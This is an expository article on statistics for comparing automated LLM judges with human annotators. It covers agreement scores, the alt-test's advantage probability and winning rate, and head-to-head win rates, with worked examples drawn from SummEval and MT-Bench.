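# Win rates and advantage probabilities for comparing automated judges

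## Judges, human labels and the usual agreement scores

An automated judge is a model that labels, scores or compares items (news summaries, chatbot answers, photographs of skin lesions) in place of a human annotator. Most judges today are large language models that follow a written prompt, and researchers use them because human annotation is slow and expensive. Once two candidate judges and several people have labelled the same items, researchers need to decide which judge should label the rest.

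The usual procedure is to score each judge's agreement with the human annotators and choose the judge with the higher score. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, lists nine such scores in common use, and they do not always favour the same judge.

### The data

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of news summaries with the human ratings needed to compare automated judges. It covers 100 randomly chosen news articles, each summarised by 16 systems, for 1,600 summaries in all. Three experts who had written about summarisation and five crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, giving 32 ratings per summary. The qualities were coherence (the sentences build into a whole), consistency (every claim follows from the article), fluency (the individual sentences are well formed) and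 relevance (the summary keeps the important content and little else). In a second round, the experts rechecked scores that were far from the other experts' and could see what the others had given.

Each annotator's ratings have to stay separate, under a name or number, so that anyone can check whether a judge does better than, say, the second expert. This information is easy to lose. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found one circulating copy of SummEval that keeps only an averaged score for each summary, and another with 1,700 rows from 17 systems. Even in the intact data, the identifier belongs to the article, so a program that uses it as a key will merge 1,600 items into 100 without warning. The choice of panel also matters, because the experts' average ratings are almost uncorrelated with the crowdworkers'.

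Many agreement scores need a single human answer per item. For categories, this is generally the majority label, the one most annotators gave. Graded ratings may have no majority, as when three experts give 3, 4 and 5, so researchers often take the mean instead. A majority label doesn't show how divided the annotators were, since a two-to-one vote and a unanimous one can produce the same label.

### Accuracy, F1 and kappa

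Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge gives the majority label. Suppose people call 90 of 100 summaries acceptable and 10 faulty, and a judge flags ten as faulty, six of them correctly. The judge is right on 86 acceptable summaries and 6 faulty ones, so its accuracy is 0.92. A program that approves every summary without reading it gets 0.90. Accuracy doesn't show which kind of item the judge gets right, which is mostly what one wants to know when one label is much more common than the other.

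F1 starts from one class, the "positive" one. Precision is the share of the judge's positive calls that are correct, recall is the share of the actual positives that the judge finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here TP counts correct positive calls, FP false alarms and FN misses. On the same items, the judge above has an F1 of 12/20 = 0.60 if "faulty" is the positive class and 172/180 = 0.96 if "acceptable" is. The formula has no term for correct negative calls, so the first score ignores the 86 correct approvals. In the second, those approvals are the true positives and largely determine the score.

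Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) object in *Balanced Accuracy* that accuracy and F1 both depend on the class balance, and that F1 also depends on an arbitrary choice of positive class. They prefer balanced accuracy, the unweighted average of the recall in each class. It is 0.78 for the judge above and 0.50 for the program that approves everything. Balanced accuracy weights a mistake on one of the ten faulty summaries nine times as heavily as a mistake on an acceptable one, which may or may not suit the application.

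With more than two classes, people usually report "macro F1", a name that covers two formulas. One averages the F1 of each class. The other averages precision and recall over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) notes that the two scores can differ by as much as 0.5. Opitz also checked 42 overview papers from shared tasks, which are competitions where teams submit classifiers for the same data, and found that fewer than a quarter gave a formula for the chosen metric. In one competition, on the sentiment of tweets, the system with the highest accuracy came fifth under the official metric.

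Cohen's kappa corrects for lucky agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement is $p_o$, and the chance agreement $p_e$ is what two raters would reach if each kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random. In the example, $p_e$ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the judge's accuracy of 0.92 becomes a kappa of 0.56, and the program that approves everything gets 0. Kappa is a clear improvement on accuracy, but it depends on the label mix through $p_e$, which makes kappas from differently balanced datasets hard to compare. Opitz also proves that an additional mistake can sometimes raise kappa.

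Published gaps between raw agreement and kappa should be interpreted with care. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which people compare two chatbot answers and pick the better one or declare a tie. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human choice on 84.9% of items but had a kappa of only 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but their figures do not quite support that. At the chance rate they give, about one third, 84.9% agreement would produce a kappa of 0.77, while a kappa of 0.51 would correspond to about 67% agreement.

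Ties are the likely explanation, because Norman and colleagues' match rate leaves out the items that people called a tie, while their kappa seems to include them. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), who built the benchmark, report a drop of the same size in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. With GPT-4 as the judge, agreement with people fell from 85% without ties to 66% with them. So about half of the gap that Norman and colleagues report probably comes from counting different items.

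### Scores for graded ratings

Accuracy, F1 and plain kappa treat mistaking a 4 for a 3 the same as mistaking a 4 for a 1. Ignoring the size of the error is a serious flaw on a scale such as SummEval's, and there are several ways to correct it.

Quadratic-weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance and compares the average penalty with the one expected by chance. Mean absolute error is just the average distance between the judge's score and the human one. Pearson correlation measures how closely the judge's scores $x_i$ and the human scores $y_i$ follow a straight line:

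$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\frac{x_i-\bar x}{s_x}\right)\left(\frac{y_i-\bar y}{s_y}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of items, $\bar x$ and $s_x$ are the mean and standard deviation of the judge's scores, and $\bar y$ and $s_y$ are the mean and standard deviation of the people's scores.

Rank correlation measures only how similarly two raters order the items. Spearman's version is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Kendall's is the number of pairs of items that the raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs (with adjustments for ties).

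An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose humans score eight summaries 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4. A lenient judge scores every summary one point too high. An erratic judge and a cautious judge both match the human scores on the first six summaries, but the erratic judge gives the last two a 1 and the cautious judge gives them a 3.

| Judge | Accuracy | Kappa | Weighted kappa | Pearson | Mean absolute error |
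|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.00 | −0.23 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Erratic | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Cautious | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.25 |

Accuracy and plain kappa cannot distinguish the erratic judge from the cautious one. Correlation ranks the lenient judge first, even though that judge never gives the right score, because the formula subtracts each rater's mean, which removes any constant offset. Rank correlation also ignores constant offsets, as well as the size of the differences between items.

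Both effects appear in real data. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge matched the experts' combined label exactly on only 66.7% of items on a five-level score, but its weighted kappa was 0.84, so most of the misses must have been near ones. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small open models with human ratings and found similarly poor Pearson correlations of 0.28 and 0.34, but the first model scored 23.0 points too high on average and the second 9.5. Correlation does not measure these offsets, so *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports the mean signed difference and the mean absolute error alongside it, which seems the sensible minimum.

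*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same worry with a two-step test. In it, 54 models graded answers that three annotators had also graded. The first step required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' mean, and 36 models passed. The second required kappas in or above the range that the annotators reached with one another, and only 27 of the 36 passed.

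A judge that is equally strict with every model is fine for ranking them, but its offset makes it bad for reporting scores. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had judges mark nine language models' answers to trivia questions. A crude program that only checked whether the response contained the reference answer agreed rather weakly with people on individual answers, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.64 (Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa). It still ranked the nine models almost perfectly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99.

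Problems arise when a judge's strictness varies. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 with a human rater's, but the gap between raw and refined code was 2.8 times as large in the judge's scores as in the rater's, almost entirely because the two scored the raw code differently. With one rater and 20 pairs, this result is only a warning, and either the judge or the rater could be wrong.

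A correlation also depends on whether scores are averaged first. Fabbri and colleagues average each system's summaries, then correlate automatic metrics with experts over the 16 systems. A correlation over the 1,600 individual summaries can differ a great deal from theirs, as the trivia example shows. Which judge correlates best with people can also depend on the quality being rated. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation with people of 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.61 for GPT-4o on SummEval's consistency ratings, while on coherence GPT-4o is slightly ahead, 0.57 to 0.54.

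Krippendorff's alpha extends chance correction to any number of raters and to graded scales, and it tolerates missing ratings:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn from the whole pool regardless of item. The user chooses the distance function that measures disagreement. If two raters give one summary a 1 and a 2 and another summary a 4 and a 5, then with squared distances $D_o$ is 1 and $D_e$ is 6.67, so alpha is 0.85. If any two different ratings count as full disagreement, alpha for the same ratings is 0, so an alpha value is almost impossible to interpret without knowing the distance function.

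Alpha also describes a whole group. It doesn't show which member disagrees with the rest, so it can't by itself be used to choose between a judge and a person. It is better suited to measuring inter-annotator agreement, which is how far the people agree among themselves. In SummEval, alpha was 0.49 for the crowdworkers. For the experts, it was 0.41 after the first round and 0.71 after the second, though some of that rise may only be because they had seen each other's scores.

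### Why there is no pass mark

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether an F1 score of 0.6 is sufficient. The answer depends on how well individual annotators score against the majority label of their colleagues. A judge with 0.6 is as good as one more annotator if they score about 0.55, but a poor substitute if they score 0.9.

Their results show how much the human baseline matters. On WAX, a dataset in which crowdworkers sort word associations into 16 types, two annotators agree only 33% of the time, and GPT-4o, with an accuracy of 0.38, passed their test for replacing annotators. On MT-Bench, two annotators agree 66% of the time, and GPT-4o failed with an accuracy of 0.68. No fixed accuracy threshold could produce both results. Sample size plays some part in the difference, since the MT-Bench annotators had each labelled about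 half as many items.

Comparing how often the judge and each annotator match the majority label is unfair to the judge, because each annotator's own vote helps determine the majority. If three annotators answer a yes/no question by tossing coins, each matches the majority label 75% of the time, since an annotator misses it only when the other two both give the opposite answer. A judge that also tosses a coin is no less skilled, but matches it only 50% of the time. Holding out each annotator in turn, and comparing both that annotator and the judge with the remaining annotators, removes this advantage.

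### Three kinds of comparison

Comparing a judge with individual annotators shows whether the judge can stand in for a person. This requires each annotator's own labels, and the procedure of Calderon and colleagues requires at least three annotators. Two measures were designed for this purpose. The advantage probability is the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as one held-out annotator, and the winning rate is the share of annotators against whom the judge passes a statistical test.

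Choosing between two judges does not require either of them to be as good as a person. Overall scores don't show which items each judge got right. If one judge is right on 80 of 100 items and the other on 78, exactly one of them may be right on as few as 2 items or as many as 42. A head-to-head win rate compares the judges item by item, giving the share of items on which one judge is closer to the human labels than the other.

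A leaderboard ranks many judges on one scale, where small differences decide the order. On MT-Bench, the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues evaluated have kappas between 0.38 and 0.51, and neighbouring judges in the ranking differ by less than 0.01 on average. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but close to the bottom on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can spot the objectively correct answer.

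## How the advantage probability and the winning rate are calculated

In the Alternative Annotator Test, or alt-test, the winning rate, ω, determines whether a judge can replace the annotators. Calderon and colleagues rank judges by a different number, the average advantage probability, ρ, which is calculated from the same comparisons. A judge can have the highest possible ρ and the lowest possible ω, as in the four-item example below.

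### Scoring one item

Each comparison uses one item and one of the people who labelled it. The procedure sets aside that annotator's label, then scores it and the judge's label separately against the remaining annotators' labels. The judge wins if its alignment score is higher than the annotator's, ties if the scores are equal, and loses if its score is lower.

For categories, the alignment score is the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label:

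$$S(f, x_i, j) = \frac{1}{|H_i|-1}\sum_{k \in H_i,\; k \ne j} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i) = h_k(x_i)\}$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the judge's label for item $i$, $h_k(x_i)$ is annotator $k$'s label, $H_i$ is the set of annotators who labelled the item, and $j$ is the annotator held out. The bold 1 equals one if the two labels match and zero if they don't. Replacing $f(x_i)$ with $h_j(x_i)$ gives the held-out annotator's score.

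For numbers, the score is the root mean squared error with a minus sign, so that higher is still better:

$$S(f, x_i, j) = -\sqrt{\frac{1}{|H_i|-1}\sum_{k \in H_i,\; k \ne j} \bigl(f(x_i) - h_k(x_i)\bigr)^2}$$

Suppose three experts rate a summary 3, 4 and 5, and the judge gives it a 4. Against the expert who gave 3, the judge scores −0.71 and the expert −1.58, so the judge wins. The judge wins by the same margin against the expert who gave 5, and ties with the expert who gave 4. A quicker way to find the winner is to check which of the two is closer to the mean of the remaining ratings. This works because the mean squared distance from a rating to a group of ratings equals the squared distance to the group's mean plus the group's variance, which is the same for the judge and the expert.

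For free text, the score is the average similarity between the judge's text and the texts of the remaining annotators. The researcher has to choose the similarity measure, and this choice can decide the result. In one dataset that Calderon and colleagues used, crowdworkers described tangrams (pictures built from a few geometric shapes) in a few words. Calderon and colleagues turned the descriptions into vectors with each of four embedding models and compared the vectors. Gemini 1.5 Flash passed the alt-test with two of the embedding models and failed with the other two.

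For researchers who care only about the order of the items, Calderon and colleagues suggest converting each annotator's ratings, and the judge's, into ranks and running the procedure on those. As with rank correlation, a constant offset in the judge's ratings then doesn't affect the result.

### A worked example

Three annotators and a judge label four items. Each cell on the right shows the judge's result, followed by the judge's alignment score and the annotator's.

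| Item | Annotators' labels | Judge | Against annotator 1 | Against annotator 2 | Against annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A, A | A | tie (1, 1) | tie (1, 1) | tie (1, 1) |
| 2 | A, A, B | A | tie (½, ½) | tie (½, ½) | win (1, 0) |
| 3 | A, B, B | A | tie (0, 0) | tie (½, ½) | tie (½, ½) |
| 4 | A, B, C | C | win (½, 0) | win (½, 0) | tie (0, 0) |

Averaging the advantage probabilities against the $m$ annotators gives ρ:

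$$\rho = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \rho_j^f, \qquad \rho_j^f = \frac{\text{wins}_j + \text{ties}_j}{n_j}$$

where $\rho_j^f$ is the advantage probability against annotator $j$ and $n_j$ is the number of items that annotator $j$ labelled. The 12 comparisons give 3 wins, 9 ties and no losses, so all three advantage probabilities are 1 and ρ = 1.

This score is surprising because the judge gave A on item 3, where the majority label was B by two votes to one. Holding out annotator 2 leaves one A and one B, so the judge's A and annotator 2's B each match one remaining label, which is a tie. The same happens with annotator 3. Annotator 1 gave the same label as the judge, which always produces a tie.

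Suppose $v_f$ annotators gave the judge's label and $v_j$ annotators, including annotator $j$, gave annotator $j$'s label. If the two labels differ, holding out annotator $j$ reduces the count for $j$'s label by one, so the procedure compares $v_f$ with $v_j - 1$. The judge therefore loses only if $j$'s label has at least two more votes than the judge's.

With three annotators, the judge can fall two votes behind only by giving a label that none of them gave. A judge that gave the dissenter's label on every split item would have a ρ of 1, and if every item split two to one, its accuracy against the majority label would be 0. More annotators reduce the problem, because on a four-to-one split, a judge that gives the dissenter's label loses to each of the other four annotators. But small panels are common. In three of the five categorical datasets that Calderon and colleagues used, items have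 three labels or fewer on average.

### The highest possible ρ

Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge has ρ = 1 if it gives every item the majority label or, for numeric labels, the mean rating. They call such a judge the optimal judge.

For categories, the proof follows from the vote count. No label has more votes than the majority label, so no annotator's label can be two votes ahead of it. If several labels tie for the most votes, any of them can serve as the majority label.

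For ratings, let $\bar h$ be the mean of all $k$ ratings of an item and $\bar r_j$ the mean of the ratings without annotator $j$'s. Then

$$\bar h - \bar r_j = \frac{h_j - \bar r_j}{k}$$

With three annotators, a judge that gives the overall mean is thus a third as far from $\bar r_j$, the mean of the remaining ratings, as annotator $j$ is. The judge wins unless annotator $j$'s rating equals $\bar r_j$, in which case they tie.

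"Optimal" means only that no judge can have a higher ρ; other judges can equal it. In the four-item example, if the judge had given B on item 3, it would have matched the majority label on every item that had one, with 4 wins and 8 ties instead of 3 wins and 9 ties. Its ρ would be 1 in both cases. Different ratings can also do equally well. If three experts give 3, 4 and 4, a judge can give either 3 or 4 without losing to any of them.

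The theorem also holds whether or not the annotators are right. If most of them make the same mistake on an item, the optimal judge makes it too.

### Testing the judge against one annotator

For the verdict, Calderon and colleagues calculate a second share, $\rho_j^h$, the share of items on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both shares. Writing $w_j$, $t_j$ and $l_j$ for the shares of wins, ties and losses,

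$$\rho_j^f = w_j + t_j, \qquad \rho_j^h = l_j + t_j, \qquad \rho_j^h - \rho_j^f = l_j - w_j$$

The test uses only the difference, so ties cancel, but ρ counts each tie as a win. Suppose that on 100 items one judge has 5 wins, 90 ties and 5 losses against an annotator, and another has 45 wins, 10 ties and 45 losses. Each judge wins as often as it loses, so the difference is 0 for both, but their advantage probabilities are 0.95 and 0.55.

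The test itself is a paired t-test. Each item gets a value $d$ of 1 for a loss, 0 for a tie and −1 for a win, and the mean of these values, $\bar d_j$, equals $l_j - w_j$. The null hypothesis is that the judge's true shortfall is at least the cost allowance ε. The test statistic is

$$t_j = \frac{\bar d_j - \varepsilon}{s_j / \sqrt{n_j}}$$

where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the $d$ values. A large negative $t_j$ gives a small p-value, and the judge passes against annotator $j$ if the p-value is small enough.

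Ties still help the judge here, but only indirectly. Each tie adds a zero, so a judge with many ties has a small $s_j$. For two judges with the same mean difference and an allowance of 0.2, $t_j$ is −6.3 for the one with 90 ties and −2.1 for the one with 10.

The t-test needs about 30 items per annotator. With fewer, Calderon and colleagues switch to the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which doesn't assume a normal distribution, but they recommend labelling more items if possible. They find 50 to 100 items enough in most cases.

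*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to the alt-test, and its authors include all three of the alt-test's. It describes the original test as requiring the same annotators to label every item. The formulas are less strict, since each annotator's average covers only the items that annotator labelled. In WAX, the dataset of word associations, an average annotator labelled 172 of 246 items. The procedure does require knowing which annotator gave each label and having enough items from each annotator.

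### The cost allowance

A judge's labels cost much less than a person's, so a slightly worse judge may still be the better choice. The allowance ε is the amount by which the judge's share of losses may exceed its share of wins. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled annotators such as undergraduates or trained workers, and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers.

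They have two reasons for this order. Replacing an expert saves more money and effort than replacing a crowdworker. Annotators who often disagree are also a weak standard for comparison, so the judge should face a stricter requirement. They accept other values if the researcher can justify them, for instance by how serious a wrong label would be.

With a positive ε, a judge can pass against an annotator even if it loses to them more often than it wins. For example, a judge with 30 wins, 130 ties and 40 losses over 200 items trails the annotator by 0.05. With the allowance for experts, $t_j$ is −3.6 and the p-value is about 0.0002, so the judge passes easily. With the allowance for crowdworkers, $t_j$ is −1.2 and the p-value is 0.12, so it fails.

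Omar and colleagues class the alt-test as a non-inferiority test for this reason. Medical researchers use such tests to show that a new drug is not worse than an old one by more than a set margin. This is a weaker claim than saying the new drug is better, so the name "winning rate" is somewhat misleading.

The verdict depends heavily on ε. In the data that Calderon and colleagues examined, nearly all judges passed when ε was above 0.3 and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. Their recommended values lie in the range where the verdict is most sensitive to ε. No formula converts money saved into a share of items, so ε remains a judgement call. A researcher who chooses ε after seeing the results can often determine the verdict, so it would be sensible to fix the value before running the judge.

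### Correcting for several annotators

A judge compared with ten annotators has ten chances to pass a test by luck. The tests also aren't independent, because each annotator's labels help determine the scores of all the others. Calderon and colleagues correct for both problems with a method from Benjamini and Yekutieli's *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (2001).

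The false discovery rate is the expected proportion of false rejections among all the null hypotheses that a procedure rejects. For the alt-test, a false rejection is a pass against an annotator whom the judge really trails by ε or more. To keep the rate at or below a chosen level $q$, sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compare the $i$-th one with

$$\frac{i}{m}\cdot\frac{q}{1 + \frac12 + \cdots + \frac1m}$$

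The procedure then takes the largest $i$ whose p-value is at or below its threshold, and rejects that null hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values.

For three annotators and $q$ = 0.05, the sum in the denominator is 1.83 and the thresholds are about 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. Suppose the p-values are 0.004, 0.020 and 0.025. The middle one is above its threshold, but the largest is below 0.027, so the judge passes against all three annotators. If the largest p-value were 0.030, only the smallest would be below its threshold, and the judge would pass against one annotator.

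An older method by Benjamini and Hochberg uses the same steps without dividing by the sum, which would make the thresholds 0.017, 0.033 and 0.050. Benjamini and Yekutieli prove that these looser thresholds are valid if the tests are independent or positively dependent in a certain sense, and that dividing by the sum makes them valid under any dependence. One of their examples of positive dependence is the comparison of many treatments with a single control. This resembles the comparison of many annotators with a single judge, except that treatments don't help to score each other as annotators do. Dividing by the sum is the more cautious choice, but it reduces statistical power. With 50 annotators the sum is 4.5, so even the most lenient threshold is only 0.011.

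Researchers who test a judge in several domains should apply the correction to all the p-values at once. With five domains and three annotators in each, that means 15 p-values. They then calculate a separate winning rate for each domain and report how many domains the judge passes in.

### The winning rate and the pass mark

The winning rate counts only the passes that survive the correction:

$$\omega = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\{\text{the judge passes against annotator } j\}$$

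The judge passes the alt-test if ω is at least 0.5. Calderon and colleagues describe this as beating the majority of annotators, but when the number of annotators is even, beating exactly half is enough. GPT-4o passed on WAX by beating exactly four of the eight crowdworkers. Calderon and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold for high-stakes uses.

If a judge really is too far behind every annotator, any pass is a false discovery. The false discovery rate then equals the chance of at least one pass, so with $q$ = 0.05, ω should be above zero at most 5% of the time.

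In the four-item example, ω is 0. With so few items, the signed-rank test is used, and its smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625. This is above all three thresholds, so no judge could pass. If the same pattern of labels were repeated ten times, giving 40 items, $t_j$ would be about −5 against each annotator even with an allowance of 0.1, and ω would be 1. In both cases, ρ is 1.

The same difficulty arises when many annotators each rate only a few items. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), in which 288 annotators rated ten pairs of texts each, reported only the advantage probability because the individual tests had too little power. With ten items, the signed-rank test can't give a p-value below 1/1,024, or about 0.001, while the strictest threshold for 288 annotators is about 0.00003. The correction would allow a pass against any annotator only if the tests for at least 36 of them reached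 that minimum p-value.

### Ranking judges by ρ

Calderon and colleagues recommend reporting ω for the chosen judge but using ρ to choose it. One reason is that ω is coarse. With three annotators it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so many judges will share a value, and in the example above, raising one p-value from 0.025 to 0.030 lowered ω from 1 to 1/3. It also depends on ε, so two researchers who set ε differently can get different rankings from the same labels. Nor does ω reflect the size of a lead, since an advantage probability of 0.9 adds as much to it as one of 0.6, provided the judge passes in both cases.

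Sample size is another reason. More items make it easier to reject a false null hypothesis, so ω tends to rise with the size of the dataset if the judge is good enough. They also make ρ more precise, but don't tend to raise or lower it.

These are good reasons not to rank judges by ω, but the case for ranking them by ρ is weaker. Calderon and colleagues find ρ easier to interpret than F1, kappa or a correlation, because it is the probability that the judge does as well as or better than a randomly chosen annotator. That is correct, but ties can make up nearly all of that probability. The judge with 5 wins and 90 ties has a much higher ρ than the judge with 45 wins and 10 ties, though neither is ahead of the annotator. The difference $l_j - w_j$, which the test already uses, has most of the same advantages as ρ. It takes many values, reflects the size of a lead and doesn't depend on ε. In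 the four-item example, it averages −0.25 for the judge and −0.33 for one that gives the majority label on item 3, so it distinguishes two judges that have the same ρ.

ρ is a mean over annotators, not over comparisons, so an annotator with 30 items counts as much as one with 300.

### Experts, unequal annotators and known answers

Changing the alignment score adapts the same procedure to somewhat different questions. Besides the adjustments below, Calderon and colleagues offer one that gives rare labels more weight.

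Sometimes researchers can afford only one expert to label a small part of the data, and they must choose between a judge and cheaper annotators for the rest. In this case, the expert's label replaces the remaining annotators' labels. For categorical labels, the alignment score becomes 1 if a label matches the expert's and 0 if it doesn't. The procedure then compares the judge with each non-expert as before.

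This version is much easier to interpret. A win is an item on which the judge matches the expert and the annotator doesn't, a loss is the reverse, and every other item is a tie. The tested difference $l_j - w_j$ is then the annotator's accuracy minus the judge's, measured against the expert's labels, and an ε of 0.1 means ten percentage points of accuracy. The weak point is the choice of non-experts, because careless or unqualified ones will make almost any judge look good. Calderon and colleagues admit that their procedure can't fully prevent this, and ask researchers to describe their annotators and publish the labels.

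If some annotators are more reliable than others, each can have a quality weight $Q_j$, perhaps from a qualification test. The weights enter twice. In the alignment score, agreeing with a better annotator counts for more, and in the winning rate, so does passing against one:

$$\omega = \frac{\sum_j Q_j\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{the judge passes against annotator } j\}}{\sum_j Q_j}$$

Suppose a dermatologist has weight 2 and two interns have weight 1 each. The dermatologist labels an image A, both interns label it B, and the judge says A. When the procedure holds out one intern, the judge's score is 2/3 and the intern's is 1/3, so the judge wins. With equal weights they would tie. The weights can also change whether the judge passes the alt-test. A judge that passes only against the dermatologist has ω = 2/4 and passes the test, but with equal weights it would have ω = 1/3 and fail.

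When a task has known correct answers, as an exam does, the answer key replaces the expert's labels. The aim is then usually to find out whether the model outperforms people, not whether it can replace them cheaply, so Calderon and colleagues set ε to 0. In their example, a model scores 70 on an exam, and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people, so its ω is only 0.33 even if its lead over that person is statistically significant.

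## What it means for one judge to be closer to humans more often

A ranking by ρ never compares two judges with each other. It compares each judge with the annotators, and the researcher then compares the two averages. A head-to-head win rate is more direct: it is the share of items on which one judge is closer to the human labels than the other. For judges A and B and $N$ items,

$$W_{AB} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{S(A, x_i) > S(B, x_i)\}$$

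Here $S$ is the alignment score, now computed over all the annotators. We don't need to hold anyone out, because neither judge's labels are among the human ones. B's win rate $W_{BA}$ is the share of items on which A loses, and the remaining items are ties.

This comparison needs less information than ρ does. With numeric ratings and squared distances, the judge closer to the annotators' mean wins, so each item's mean rating is enough. With categories, the number of votes for each label is enough.

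The choice of distance still matters. Suppose three annotators rate a summary 3, 3 and 5, judge A gives it a 3 and judge B gives it a 4. B is closer to the mean of 3.67, so it wins under squared distance. But A is closer to two of the three annotators, and its average absolute distance from all three is 0.67, compared with 1 for B. Most of the examples below avoid this problem by using one human label per item and measuring a judge's error as its distance from that label.

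### Pitman closeness and the probability of superiority

The statistician E. J. G. Pitman proposed the same kind of comparison in 1937 for estimators, which are rules for guessing an unknown quantity from a sample. As Yoo (1993), in *On Pitman domination*, summarises it, estimator X is closer than estimator Y if

$$P\bigl(|X-\theta| < |Y-\theta|\bigr) > \tfrac12$$

for every possible true value θ. For automated judges, the human label takes the place of θ and the items take the place of repeated samples. Pitman's condition is stricter in one respect. It must hold at every θ separately, while a head-to-head win rate pools all the items, so a judge can be ahead overall and behind on every summary that people rated 1.

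When two estimators often coincide, each may have a probability below one half of being strictly closer to the true value than the other. Khattree and Sen (2000), in a letter to *The American Statistician*, encountered this problem with two estimates of a proportion. They followed a suggestion by Nayak and compared the probability that the first is at least as close as the second with the probability that the second is at least as close as the first. The alt-test makes the same comparison between a judge and a held-out annotator.

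Psychologists arrived at a similar measure when they looked for a plain way to describe the difference between two groups. McGraw and Wong proposed the "common language effect size" in 1992. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, works through their example of height. Men average 69.7 inches with a standard deviation of 2.8, and women 64.3 inches with a standard deviation of 2.6. If both distributions are normal, then

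$$z = \frac{69.7-64.3}{\sqrt{2.8^2+2.6^2}} = 1.41$$

and a random man is taller than a random woman 92% of the time. Later researchers dropped the assumption of normality and, as Ruscio and Gera (2013) note, gave the result several different names. "Probability of superiority" is one of the common ones. Vargha and Delaney (2000), in *A Critique and Improvement of the CL Common Language Effect Size Statistics*, offer a version called A that works for any scale with an order, including scales with ties, each of which counts as half a win.

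These measures normally assume that the two scores are drawn independently, but two judges label the same items. McGraw and Wong suggested subtracting a term for the correlation when the scores come in pairs. Wuensch objects that this exaggerates the effect. For instance, if brothers' and sisters' heights had a correlation of 0.5, the adjusted formula would give 98% instead of 92%. Both figures are correct, since a man is taller than an unrelated woman 92% of the time and, with that correlation, would be taller than his own sister 98% of the time. The paired figure is the relevant one for two judges because we want to compare how well they do on the same summary.

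### When labels are only right or wrong

With a single correct label per item, a judge is either right or wrong, and A wins exactly when A is right and B is wrong. Let $a$ be the number of items that only A gets right, $b$ the number that only B gets right, and $c$ the number that both get right. Then

$$\text{Acc}_A - \text{Acc}_B = \frac{c+a}{N} - \frac{c+b}{N} = \frac{a-b}{N} = W_{AB}-W_{BA}$$

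One judge's wins minus its losses, as a share of items, equals its lead in accuracy over the other judge. The judge with more wins is therefore always the more accurate one, and a researcher who already has both accuracies doesn't need to count wins to find out which judge is ahead. Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are also impossible, because each judge has a single accuracy and the judges can be ranked by it.

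The result of comparing two judges depends on how strictly "right" is defined. If five annotators give three votes to one label, two to a second and none to a third, a judge that gives the second label is closer to the annotators than one that gives the third, though both miss the majority label. A head-to-head comparison by vote share counts this as a win for the closer judge, but accuracy counts both judges as wrong.

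The counts add information about how much the judges differ. If two judges get 90 and 85 of 100 items right, there may be only five items on which just one judge is right, and the better judge may get all five. Or the better judge may be right alone on 15 items and the weaker one on 10. The gap is five points in both cases, but the evidence for it is much stronger in the first.

McNemar's test measures this strength. It uses only the discordant items, those on which exactly one judge is right. If the judges are equally good, each discordant item is equally likely to favour either of them, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

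$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(a,b)} \binom{a+b}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{a+b}$$

with 1 as the maximum. For the 5–0 split, $p$ is 2/32, or about 0.06. For the 15–10 split it is about 0.42.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a small example with two methods and 20 problems. One method fixes eight of the other's mistakes and introduces one new mistake, so its accuracy is 35 percentage points higher. The significance test ignores the 11 problems on which both methods succeed or both fail, and the 8–1 split on the remaining nine has a p-value of 0.04.

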